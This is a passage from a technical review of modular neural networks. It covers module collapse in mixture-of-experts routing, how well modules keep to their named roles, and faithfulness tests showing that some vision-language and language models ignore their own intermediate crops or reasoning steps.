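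The scores also changed while the network was processing a single input. With many connections, they dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. If one image appeared before the other, both modules at first specialised in the only digit available. A test of specialisation can therefore give different results at different points during processing.

These networks are small, and the measures are based on the assumption that any division of labour follows the two modules the designers built. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) shows how such an assumption can mislead. In one kind of recurrent network, most individual neurons contributed about equally to two tasks, but combinations of neurons separated the tasks clearly. Other work gives some support for the role of tight resources. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural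 networks* (2026) reports that training for sparsity produced functional modules in networks designed without them, and Rossigneux (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of neurons in an image classifier compete for inputs.

### Module collapse

In these experiments, the designers decided which module received which data. In a *mixture of experts*, a network called a router chooses for each input, and the modules, called experts, have no names. The router has to learn at the same time as the modules, which *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Plan predictors trained without example plans have the same problem.

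The usual result is *module collapse*, in which a few modules process all the inputs. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that their router tended to select the same few experts every time. Those experts trained faster, so the router selected them even more.

When the output is an average of the experts weighted by the router's probabilities, the gradient for each expert is multiplied by its probability. An expert with probability 0.9 therefore gets nine times the training signal of one with 0.1, other things being equal. The router also becomes slow to shift probability back to a neglected expert. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analysed two experts with a steady signal in favour of the neglected one in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, and found that its recovery time is inversely proportional to its probability. An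 expert at 0.001 would need about ten times as long to recover as one at 0.01. If the router runs only the top few experts on an example, the others get no gradient from it.

The same feedback can produce specialisation. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) describes how, when an expert has a small advantage on some inputs, the router sends it more of them, which increases the advantage. Experts divide the work if different ones are ahead on different inputs, but routing collapses if one expert is ahead on everything.

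Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for using experts unevenly. They summed the router's weights for each expert over a batch of examples, divided the variance of those sums by the square of their mean, and multiplied the result by a constant that the designer chooses. For four experts, sums of 70, 10, 10 and 10 give a penalty of 1.08 times that constant, and equal sums give a penalty of zero.

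Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided collapse without a penalty, by changing how often the system reconsiders its choices. Their method stores a choice of modules for every training example, initially at random, and then alternates between two steps:

1. For a small batch of examples, sample ten alternative choices from the router. Replace the stored choice if an alternative has a higher value of p(answer | input, choice) × p(choice | input).
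2. Keep all the stored choices fixed for 15 gradient updates. Train the modules on the examples assigned to them, and train the router to predict the assignments.

These numbers are from their language experiment. The random start gives every module some examples, and the updates in step 2 let each module learn from them before the next comparison. Kirsch and colleagues stress that collapse returns with too few updates between reassignments.

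They tracked two entropies, which measure how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy for a single example should be low, because the router should put nearly all the probability on one choice. The entropy of the probabilities averaged over a batch should be high, because different examples should use different modules. In a test with two kinds of data, one needing a rotation and the other a rescaling, the first entropy fell to zero, the second settled near log 2, the maximum for two modules, and each module learned one of the operations.

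On a language task, the method chose one of 15 small modules for each word. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, was 229.7. Training the same system with REINFORCE gave 240.8, and using one fixed module gave 247.4. Some modules specialised in numerals or the beginnings of sentences. On a small image dataset, however, the modular network fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but did no better on new images, because the router, which chooses the modules, had overfitted.

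Reducing routing collapse, in which a few experts handle most inputs, doesn't guarantee better accuracy. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition system that effectively used 1.88 of its seven experts. Combining different types of input before the expert layer raised this to 3.25, but accuracy did not improve.

### Given and learned assignments

Using every module is a much weaker condition than giving each one its own job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured the two separately, on artificial tasks where they knew the correct division. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label c that selects a rule, and the answer is

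y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own α and β. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and as many modules as rules. They compared four systems:

- *Monolithic*: one large network without modules.
- *Modular*: the weight of each module depends on the numbers and the label.
- *Modular-op*: the weights depend only on the label, so the numbers can't distract the router.
- *GT-Modular*: the designer assigns each rule to its own module (GT stands for "ground truth").

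One of their measures of collapse is 1 − R · min p(m), where R is the number of rules and p(m) is how often module m is active. It depends only on the least-used module. One of their measures of specialisation is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, meaning how much the active module reveals about the rule. Low values are better for both. These are the values for three made-up ways of assigning four equally common rules to four modules:

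| Assignment | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every rule uses all modules equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The second assignment would satisfy a penalty for uneven use perfectly, although its modules haven't divided the work at all.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models across three types of network. Systems given the correct assignment won most comparisons and learned faster. Modular systems that had to learn the assignment usually beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. As the number of rules increased, the systems that learned the assignment showed more collapse and less specialisation, and the benefit of a correct assignment grew. With only a few rules, the monolithic network was sometimes as good or better.

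The Modular-op results are particularly relevant to plans. Its router received only the label that identified the rule, so it just had to learn to send each label to a different module. Modular-op collapsed less than the ordinary modular system but was still far from the correct assignment, so backpropagation failed to find a division that the network could easily represent.

The size of the gap may depend on the set-up. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each system, and their routers always averaged the modules instead of picking one. They also gave every system unlimited data, so their results give little evidence about whether modules help when data are scarce. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) found the same kind of difficulty in predicting sums of sine waves. An ordinary modular network did worse than a monolithic one, but a modular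 network that started from a better estimate of the right division beat both.

### Training modules with plans supplied

If a designer can write plans, the system is like GT-Modular, because the plan assigns the work to modules and no router has to learn the division. This is a good reason to collect plans, especially for a system with many sub-tasks. With only two or three sub-tasks, modules may not improve accuracy, and the reason to use them is that people can read the steps.

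The plans also have to be correct, because incorrect plans create modules such as attend[likely] that have no role to learn. Training a plan predictor together with the modules can bring back the feedback that causes collapse, but training the predictor on correct plans first reduces this risk.

Supplying plans does less to make modules learn their intended roles than the GT-Modular results might suggest. Each example in GT-Modular used one module, whose output led almost directly to the answer, so a module that computed the wrong rule would raise the loss. In classify[color](attend[truck]), the loss depends on both modules together, so attend[truck] could pass on a code for the colour without raising the loss.

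The other results suggest ways to make that kind of sharing harder. Each module should receive only the inputs its role needs, and the channel between modules should be narrow. Even an attention map can carry far more than the single bit that the digit task requires, which leaves room for a private code. The training questions should also separate features that usually appear together, such as trucks and roads. Smaller modules may help too, but a module that is too small for its sub-task will do it badly or depend on another module.

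I trust the direction of these effects more than any threshold. The experiments used a linear network, two modules of 25 neurons and a set of simple arithmetic rules, so we can't infer from them how narrow the channel in a visual system should be. None of the experiments trained a chain of named modules from final answers, so they can't show how often the modules in such a chain would learn their intended roles.

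Evidence from larger networks is mixed. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), a penalty for uneven use kept all the experts active, and most became strongly associated with one or two classes of image. The experts in language models seem harder to label. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run in OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Each expert's features fell into about 11 groups of meaning, though they were more closely related than a random selection. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that unrelated prompts could activate exactly the same experts in gpt-oss. The experts in these language models never had named roles, so these results aren't evidence against supplying plans, but they suggest that routing alone rarely produces modules a person could name.

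## Checking each module's output against its role

The quickest way to check a trained module is to run it on some images and look at its output, if people can read it. Johnson and colleagues' modules output arrays of 25,088 numbers, so inspecting them requires an indirect picture, calculated from gradients, of which parts of the image mattered. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) showed in *Transparency by Design* that such pictures can mislead. They made one for a step that should mark a brown cylinder, then replaced the later module that identifies a colour with one that identifies a size. The picture changed, although the output of the marking step stayed the same.

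### Looking at attention maps

In Mascharka and colleagues' network, every module that should locate something outputs an attention map, which people can view directly. Each value in a map can be anything from 0 to 1, so a module that looks for cars can give full attention to two cars at once. After training on CLEVR with correct plans, the final version of the network answered 99.1% of the test questions correctly.

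Mascharka and colleagues looked at the maps and found two faults. The first was that Attention[large] marked the large objects strongly but also put faint attention on the background. Later modules could ignore places without objects, so the faint attention didn't reduce accuracy and nothing in training pushed it to zero. Adding a small penalty on the size of the attention values removed most of it. The second fault was that the 14 × 14 grid was too coarse to separate objects standing close together, and in one example the network misidentified a cylinder as a sphere. A 28 × 28 grid fixed this.

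They also measured the effect of both changes by generating 1,000 new images and 10,000 questions and checking how often the centre of mass of an attended region fell on the right object. In the results below, precision falls when a module marks things it shouldn't, and recall falls when it misses things it should mark.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7 |
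| With the penalty | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5 |
| With the penalty and the finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1 |

The answers gave almost no hint of the difference between the first two versions. (Most of the original's errors were on the background. Counting only attention on objects, its precision was 0.95.)

These are very good scores, but they cover only the Attention modules, on computer-generated scenes. The test is also lenient about a region's extent, since a region passes if it covers just the middle of an object or spills over equally on all sides. The modules that name a property or compare two properties output arrays instead of maps, so nobody can look at what they do. Mascharka and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because a question such as "what shape?" has no place in the image to highlight, but it leaves the last steps of every plan unchecked.

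The result of a check also depends on which images people choose. In another experiment, the network trained on images with no cyan cubes. Attention[cube] then marked the grey and blue cubes in a test image but missed the cyan one. Someone who had checked only cubes like those in the training images would have concluded that the module worked.

### Asking people whether the steps make sense

Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that researchers often called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. They compared their Stack network with MAC, which also shows where it attends in the image and the question at each step but has no named modules. They recruited raters for this comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example.

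In the first test, raters saw 200 examples from each system, with the attention at every step and the final answer. They rated how well they could understand what the system was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw the steps without the answer and predicted whether the system had answered correctly. This test used 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each system, so guessing would score 50%.

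| System | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions of success or failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack network, trained with expert plans | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 |
| Stack network, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 |

The raters found the Stack network's steps much clearer than MAC's, though MAC's twelve steps also gave them more to follow. Clear steps didn't help the raters much in predicting failure. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy excludes chance only for the Stack network trained without expert plans, and they still predicted wrongly for that network three times in eight.

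The system with the clearest steps had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the expert plans without using them to solve the questions, so its steps looked sensible but revealed little about how it reached its answers. That would be an important warning about supplying plans, but the evidence is weak because, with 200 examples per system, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. So could the Stack network's six-point lead over MAC.

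Jacovi and Goldberg would reject both tests as measures of faithfulness. Clarity ratings measure how convincing the steps are, and predictions can mislead too. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to predict its failures, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Hu and colleagues' raters also judged each run as a whole, so even a correct prediction of failure didn't identify the module at fault.

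### Scoring modules against hand-drawn boxes

Finding the module at fault requires deciding what each module should have output and comparing that with its actual output. Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness this way on networks that work with photographs and with text.

Their visual task was NLVR2, in which a system sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image. Each module then gives every box a probability of belonging in its output. Four types of module received scores:

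- find[dogs] should mark all the dogs.
- filter[black] should keep the black things among the boxes it receives.
- relocate[tongue] should move from a dog to its tongue.
- with-relation should keep the objects that stand in a given relation to other objects.

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct plan for every sentence, along with the words each module should use, so a parser's mistake couldn't lower a module's score. Experts then annotated 536 examples by drawing the boxes each module should have marked.

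The detector's boxes never coincide exactly with the experts' boxes, so the method needs a rule for when two boxes count as the same. It divides the area where they overlap by the total area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). Two boxes are aligned if their IoU is above 0.5. A module marks a proposed box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The scores are

precision = marked boxes that align with an expert's box / all marked boxes

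recall = experts' boxes that align with a marked box / all experts' boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a made-up example, a photograph shows two black dogs, A and B, and a white dog, C. The module find[dogs] should mark all three.

| Proposed box | Aligned with | Probability from find[dogs] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog A | 0.9 |
| 2 | dog A | 0.7 |
| 3 | dog B | 0.8 |
| 4 | dog C | 0.2 |
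| 5 | none (it contains a cushion) | 0.6 |

The module marks boxes 1, 2, 3 and 5. Three of these four align with a dog, so precision is 0.75. Two of the three dogs have a marked box, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67), or 0.71.

Several proposed boxes can lie on one object, as boxes 1 and 2 do here, so precision counts proposed boxes and recall counts the experts' boxes. If recall also counted proposed boxes, a module that proposed five boxes around a single dog would get a recall of 5.

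### Scoring modules that read text

Subramanian and colleagues used a different score for DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that often need counting or arithmetic. Here a module such as find[touchdown] spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the paragraph. For 215 questions, they wrote out the correct plan and labelled the spans of text that each module should select. If pⱼ is the probability on word j, the score is

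I = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ pⱼ)

where the inner sum covers the words in span i and the outer sum covers all the correct spans. Lower is better. Suppose there are two correct spans and the module puts 0.5 of its probability on one and 0.25 on the other. Using natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If the module put 0.9 on the first and 0.01 on the second, the score would rise to 4.71, so the measure punishes a module heavily for missing a span.

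This score is harder to interpret than F1. Two separate spans can get at most half the probability each, so even a perfect module scores 1.39 rather than zero, and the best possible score rises with the number of spans. The network trained with some example plans averaged 11.2. A module could get that score by failing completely, giving a single correct span a probability of about 0.00001, or by making a reasonable attempt, giving each of five correct spans about 0.11. The DROP scores are therefore better for comparing versions of a network on the same questions than for judging whether any one version is faithful.

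### High accuracy with unfaithful modules

The basic visual network was trained on final answers and correct plans, without targets for the individual modules. It classified 71.2% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.7% for LXMERT, the pretrained image-and-text network it was built on. Its modules' overall F1 was 0.11. Because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object, Subramanian and colleagues also calculated the highest F1 possible with its boxes, 0.89.

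| Module | F1 of the basic network | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| find | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| filter | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| with-relation | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| relocate | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| All four together | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The lowest score belongs to find, the simplest of the four and the one on which the others depend.

The F1 score depends on how it is calculated. The 0.11 is the mean of the F1 scores for each example. Pooling the boxes from all the examples also gives 0.11. Only about 7% of the boxes that the modules marked were correct, and they covered 29% of the boxes that the experts had drawn. Averaging over each use of a module in each image gives 0.39, against a maximum of 0.92. A more forgiving version, which doesn't penalise a marked box that partly overlaps a correct one, gives 0.25. By all these methods, the basic network had the lowest overall F1 of the six versions tested. Changes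 to the design and training raised the score to 0.47 by the original method, so the low score wasn't just a fault of the measure.

The typical failure is that one module does another's work. For example, the plan for the sentence "there are two black dogs" counts the output of filter[black](find[dogs]). If find[dogs] marks only the black dogs, filter[black] can pass them on unchanged. The count is still right, so training doesn't penalize this. find[dogs] can also learn this behavior easily, because the network computes its vector for the word "dogs" from the whole sentence, and that vector can include the information that the dogs should be black.

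The merger should cause errors when a plan also counts the output of find[dogs] by itself, as the plan for "all the dogs are black" does. If find[dogs] had dropped the white dog, the count of dogs would equal the count of black dogs, and the answer would be true. Yet the basic network correctly answered false despite missing a dog.

The count module is the likely explanation. In the basic network, it receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can do some of the finding and filtering itself. In another example, find gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, but count still output the correct number, three.

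Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this kind of failure a *reasoning shortcut*. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives a small example. A network reads two handwritten digits, and a fixed rule determines whether their sum is odd or even. The network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right. The rule uses only the network's readings, so the example shows that right answers prove little about the readings even when the system cannot bypass them.

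The harm appears when someone reuses the module in a new plan. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its red-light detector can also respond to pedestrians without causing any wrong decisions. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, a system that has been registering pedestrians as red lights will find no pedestrians and drive on. Testing the original decisions would not reveal the fault, but comparing the detector's output with labelled images would.

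### Small objects and disputed outputs

A module may score low because it had too few training examples, rather than because it has the wrong role. In Subramanian and colleagues' error analysis, find[dogs] averaged 0.71, while the scores for a barbell, a roll of toilet paper and a safety pin were 0.29, 0.22 and 0.05. (These figures seem to come from one of the improved networks, since find averaged only 0.12 in the basic one.) Dogs are common in NLVR2 and the other three objects are rare, which may explain the difference.

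The overlap rule is also harsher on small objects. If a detector's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the left, its IoU with a correct box 100 pixels wide is 80/120, or 0.67, which passes. With a box 40 pixels wide, the same error gives 20/60, or 0.33, which fails. This probably explains some of the low scores for relocate, whose correct boxes covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find. Things like water, grass and ground have no clear edges, so two careful people could draw quite different boxes for them.

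The method also depends on people knowing what the correct output is. This is easy for find[dogs], but some plans use modules in odd ways. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out, the supplied plan finds the brown dog, finds the brown dog's exposed tongue, and then uses with-relation to check that the dog is with the tongue. The last step is redundant, so it would be reasonable for the module to learn to do nothing there. When a module outputs a colour or a comparison, people can't mark the correct output by drawing a box.

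For these reasons, the score is most useful when read as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness instead of declaring a system faithful or not, because any explanation simplifies what a network does and so will be wrong for some inputs. A builder could reasonably trust the find module to locate dogs but not safety pins. Subramanian and colleagues present their measure as an example of such grading.

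### Scores for the steps of newer systems

Newer vision-language models often crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. The crop's role is much like that of attend[truck], because it should contain whatever the question is about. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in large photographs. For the questions that two open models had answered correctly, they had GPT-4o judge whether any of the crops contained the object. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. The test was generous, since one good crop among several was enough.

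*Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (Hodemon, Chaouch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring a plan step by step. Its model, Composer, writes out a sequence of named steps, such as recognising an object and then checking its colour, and gives a region of the image for each, though it has no separate modules. GQA provides a program for every question, so the paper could check the sequence and the regions on 3,959 examples.

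Composer was tested in two versions, one that writes the coordinates of each box as text and one that points to numbered patches of the image. In the first, the average overlap with the correct regions was 60.0% when the answer was right and 38.3% when it was wrong. In the second, it was 62.4% and 43.5%. Wrong answers thus tended to come with worse regions, unlike in the basic module network, where the problem did not show in the accuracy. However, Composer had been trained on the correct steps and regions.

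In the version that points to patches, when the sequence of steps was correct, the answer was right 76% of the time. A confusing question or a cluttered image could spoil both the steps and the answer without either affecting the other, so Hodemon and colleagues' inference that the steps drive the answer doesn't follow.

### Whether later steps use a correct output

As with attend[truck] and classify[color], a perfect F1 for find[dogs] wouldn't prove that count relied on find's boxes. Recent experiments test whether a model relies on an intermediate output by changing that output. Most of them are on models that crop images, and they show that a model can produce a correct intermediate output without using it.

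The CodeV model is a good example, because Hou and colleagues rewarded it during training for crops that contained useful evidence. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced CodeV's first crop with one centred on the correct object. In 87.9% of cases, the model wrote in its next reasoning step that the object wasn't there. DeepEyes made the opposite error, reporting that it saw the object 98.8% of the time when given a random crop without it.

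Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this developed. During training, the model's accuracy without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that once a model can answer the training questions from the whole image, rewarding correct answers no longer trains it to read the crop. The LSTM in the 2015 module network had a similar effect on its modules.

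A model's description of a crop may differ from the use it makes of it, however, so the effect on the answers is better evidence. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with a random one of the same shape from the same image. These are some of the results on V\*:

| Model | Accuracy with its own crops (%) | Accuracy with random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|
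| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

The first three models hardly needed their crops. The other two clearly responded to them, but the drop in accuracy exaggerates how much. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones, and 84.8% of its runs reached the crop limit. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

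They also measured single steps. Let g be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. They calculated g after the real crop and again after a random crop, keeping everything before it the same, and took the difference:

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

For DeepEyes, a real crop raised g by 0.412 on average and a random crop raised it by 0.359, so the crop's content contributed only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised g by 0.200 and a random crop by 0.001, so nearly all of the increase came from the content.

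A model that uses its crops can still show a small gain if its confidence in the answer was already high. Qwen3-VL-8B's g was above 0.95 before 64% of its crops, which left almost nothing to gain. The content of the remaining crops contributed 0.55 on average.

Whether a model uses its intermediate results therefore depends partly on whether the questions require them. *VisualNeedle* (2026) is a benchmark designed to require details from the crops. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56% on it with real crops and 12% when every crop was black. A builder testing a module network should likewise choose questions that the later modules can't answer by themselves.

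Language models that write out intermediate steps as text show the same weakness. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the steps into the answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a grading checklist as true or false and then adds up the points. They checked whether each model's answer agreed with its steps, then edited the steps and checked whether the answer changed to match.

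Across twelve open-weight models, the pass rate for both checks together was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than for the first check alone on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace of a computer program 74% of the time but passed both checks only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result from the program itself. The trace therefore didn't determine the answer, though ignoring a falsified trace is arguably sensible. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool calculate the answer from the steps, most of the gap disappeared.

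One could run the same kind of test on a module network with the 536 annotated NLVR2 examples. After replacing the output of find[dogs] with the boxes the experts drew, one could remove one dog's box and check whether the count falls by one.

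## Changing design and training so that modules keep to their roles

A module can perform a neighbouring module's task only if its design allows it, and it does so when nothing in training prevents it. Subramanian and colleagues changed both the design and the training of the networks they had tested, and measured the effect on the modules. They started from the visual network that had an accuracy of 71.2% and an F1 of 0.11.

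### A counter that can do the finding

Every plan in that network counts boxes near its end. Even a check that something exists works by testing whether the count is at least one. In the basic network, the count module (Layer-count) receives a probability pᵢ and a vector of visual features vᵢ for each of the 36 boxes in an image. It computes

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₃₆v₃₆

and passes the result through a small trained network that outputs a number. The features let Layer-count do the finding and filtering itself, which leaves training little reason to correct the probabilities from find and filter.

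Sum-count removes this freedom. It ignores the features and adds up the probabilities, with no trainable weights. Training can therefore correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities that earlier modules output. However, the derivative of the sum with respect to every pᵢ is 1, so when the count is too low, the gradient pushes the probabilities of all the boxes up equally. Find can learn which boxes contain dogs only by training on many images.

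Adding probabilities is also a crude way to count. If filter gives 20 boxes a probability of 5% each, Sum-count returns a count of one, though there is probably no such object. When two boxes overlap on the same dog, marking both counts the dog twice, so find learns to leave one unmarked. This may be why the Sum-count network had the highest precision of the six versions tested, 0.49, and the lowest recall, 0.31.

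Graph-count is a compromise taken from earlier work on counting objects in photographs. It treats each box as a node in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 weights and never receives the visual features. Each replacement raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28. Accuracy fell to 68.4% with Sum-count and 69.6% with Graph-count.

### Word vectors that carry the whole sentence

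A module can also get too much information from its word's vector. LXMERT, the pretrained network the modules are built on, computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. In the plan filter[red](find[car]), the vector for "car" can therefore lead the find module to mark only red cars, which leaves nothing for the filter module to remove.

In one example, find[llamas] marked none of the llamas in a picture. The sentence also contained the word "eating", and Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the module was looking for llamas that were eating.

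To fix this, they *decontextualised* the input by blanking out every word except those assigned to the module, so that LXMERT computes the vector for "car" without "red". Find[llamas] then marked the llamas correctly. Adding this to Graph-count raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%. Some loss is unsurprising, because context can be useful. The word "mouse" alone, for example, doesn't show whether a module should look for an animal or a computer accessory.

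### Targets borrowed from another dataset

Even a well-designed module may not learn its intended role if training never shows it a correct output. Drawing boxes for thousands of NLVR2 sentences would be expensive, so Subramanian and colleagues took targets from GQA, whose photographs already had labelled objects. They chose questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only the find and filter modules.

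For each module, a proposed box counted as a positive example if its overlap (IoU) with a correct box was above 0.75, and as a negative example if it was below 0.25. The extra loss was −log p for a positive box and −log(1 − p) for a negative box. These targets were used only for pretraining. During later training on NLVR2, the modules again learned only from final answers.

With Graph-count, this raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 and left accuracy unchanged. These are the results for all six versions:

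| Version | Accuracy (%) | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
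| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Decontextualising added 0.05 and pretraining added 0.08, but together they added 0.19. One plausible reason is that training on the GQA targets gets the find module to mark all the cars, which it can do more reliably when its input doesn't also contain "red".

The full set of changes cost 2.5 points of accuracy and brought F1 to a little over half of the 0.89 that was possible with the detector's boxes. Most of the gain went to find and filter, the two modules with targets. Relocate had none, and its score fell from 0.27 to 0.21. (With the boxes from all examples pooled, it rose from 0.05 to 0.11, so it is hard to say whether relocate improved.)

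### Shortcuts and rough targets for text

The text network had a more obvious way to bypass its sub-task modules. Some questions about a paragraph need reasoning that no combination of those modules can express, so Subramanian and colleagues added an extract-answer module, which picks the answer directly from the paragraph. Like the LSTM in the 2015 system, this module can answer without the others. Whenever the plan predictor chooses it, the other modules get no training from that question, and the underlying language model, BERT, learns to do the reasoning internally.

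Removing extract-answer from a network trained without example plans improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9, where lower is better. It also lowered the network's score for answering DROP questions by 2.7 points of F1, which here measures the overlap between the words in the predicted and correct answers.

Leaving out the shortcut creates another problem if the training set still contains questions that the modules can't handle. Gupta, Lin and colleagues, who designed most of the text modules, found in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019) that training on such questions pushes the modules towards jobs they weren't meant to do and makes them worse at their own. They therefore trained on a subset of DROP that their modules could cover. A builder who wants readable steps would do well to do the same, and to send the remaining questions to a separate system that shares no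 weights with the modules.

Gupta and colleagues also identified why training on answers alone can teach a module the wrong behavior. For "how many yards was the shortest goal?", the training answer gives only the length of the shortest goal. The find-num module should output the lengths of all the goals, but training rewards it even if it outputs only the shortest.

They generated rough training targets automatically. For questions about the longest or shortest touchdown, they found every occurrence of "touchdown" in the paragraph, assumed that the nearest number was its length, and trained find-num to output those numbers. They did something similar for dates. The rule must sometimes pick the wrong number, and they applied it to only 1,000 of their 20,000 training questions, but the question-answering score still rose from 76.3 to 77.4.

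A weaker hint helped more: an extra loss that rewarded the find-num, find-date and relocate modules for putting their attention anywhere within ten words of the phrase in question. In a smaller network without BERT, this raised the score from 57.3 to 73.1. The version with BERT failed to train without this loss.

Those are scores for answers. Subramanian and colleagues later measured the modules:

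| Text network | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example plans, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example plans, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example plans, no module targets | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example plans and module targets | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example plans, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Adding the targets improved the module score from 11.2 to 6.5 and didn't reduce the answer score. The targets applied only to find-num and find-date, yet the score for find improved from 13.7 to 7.6. Find-num works on whatever find has marked, so it can output the lengths of all the touchdowns only if find marks them all. A builder who can supply targets for only one module should consider choosing a module late in the chain whose output depends on the modules before it.

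Example plans alone didn't have this effect. The network that had them but no module targets got the worst module score in the table.

In the last row, Subramanian and colleagues removed modules such as find-max-num, which picks out the item with the largest number. The plan for "the longest touchdown" is then just find[touchdown], so find also has to pick out the longest one. They describe the resulting score of 8.4 as a deterioration, but it is worse only than 6.5, the score with module targets, and is an improvement on 11.2. The reasoning behind the test is still sound, because if a plan omits a step, some other module has to do it.

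### Making related questions agree

Two questions can sometimes supervise each other when nobody can write even a rough target for a module's output. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) noticed that "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both need find[field goal]. The module should give the same output for both questions when they are about the same paragraph, but in practice it didn't. BERT gave "field goal" a different vector in each question, and when a question asked about the longest or shortest field goal, find picked out that one directly.

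They added a penalty for disagreement. If P and Q are the module's outputs for the two questions, the penalty is

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

Suppose a paragraph mentions two field goals. For the question about the longest, the find module puts 0.9 of its attention on one field goal and 0.1 on the other. For the counting question, it puts 0.5 on each. The penalty is 0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88, and it falls to zero only when the two outputs match.

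Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since the find module could produce the same wrong output for both questions. The penalty is useful because each question rules out a different shortcut. If find marks only the longest field goal, the count and the answer about the shortest are both wrong.

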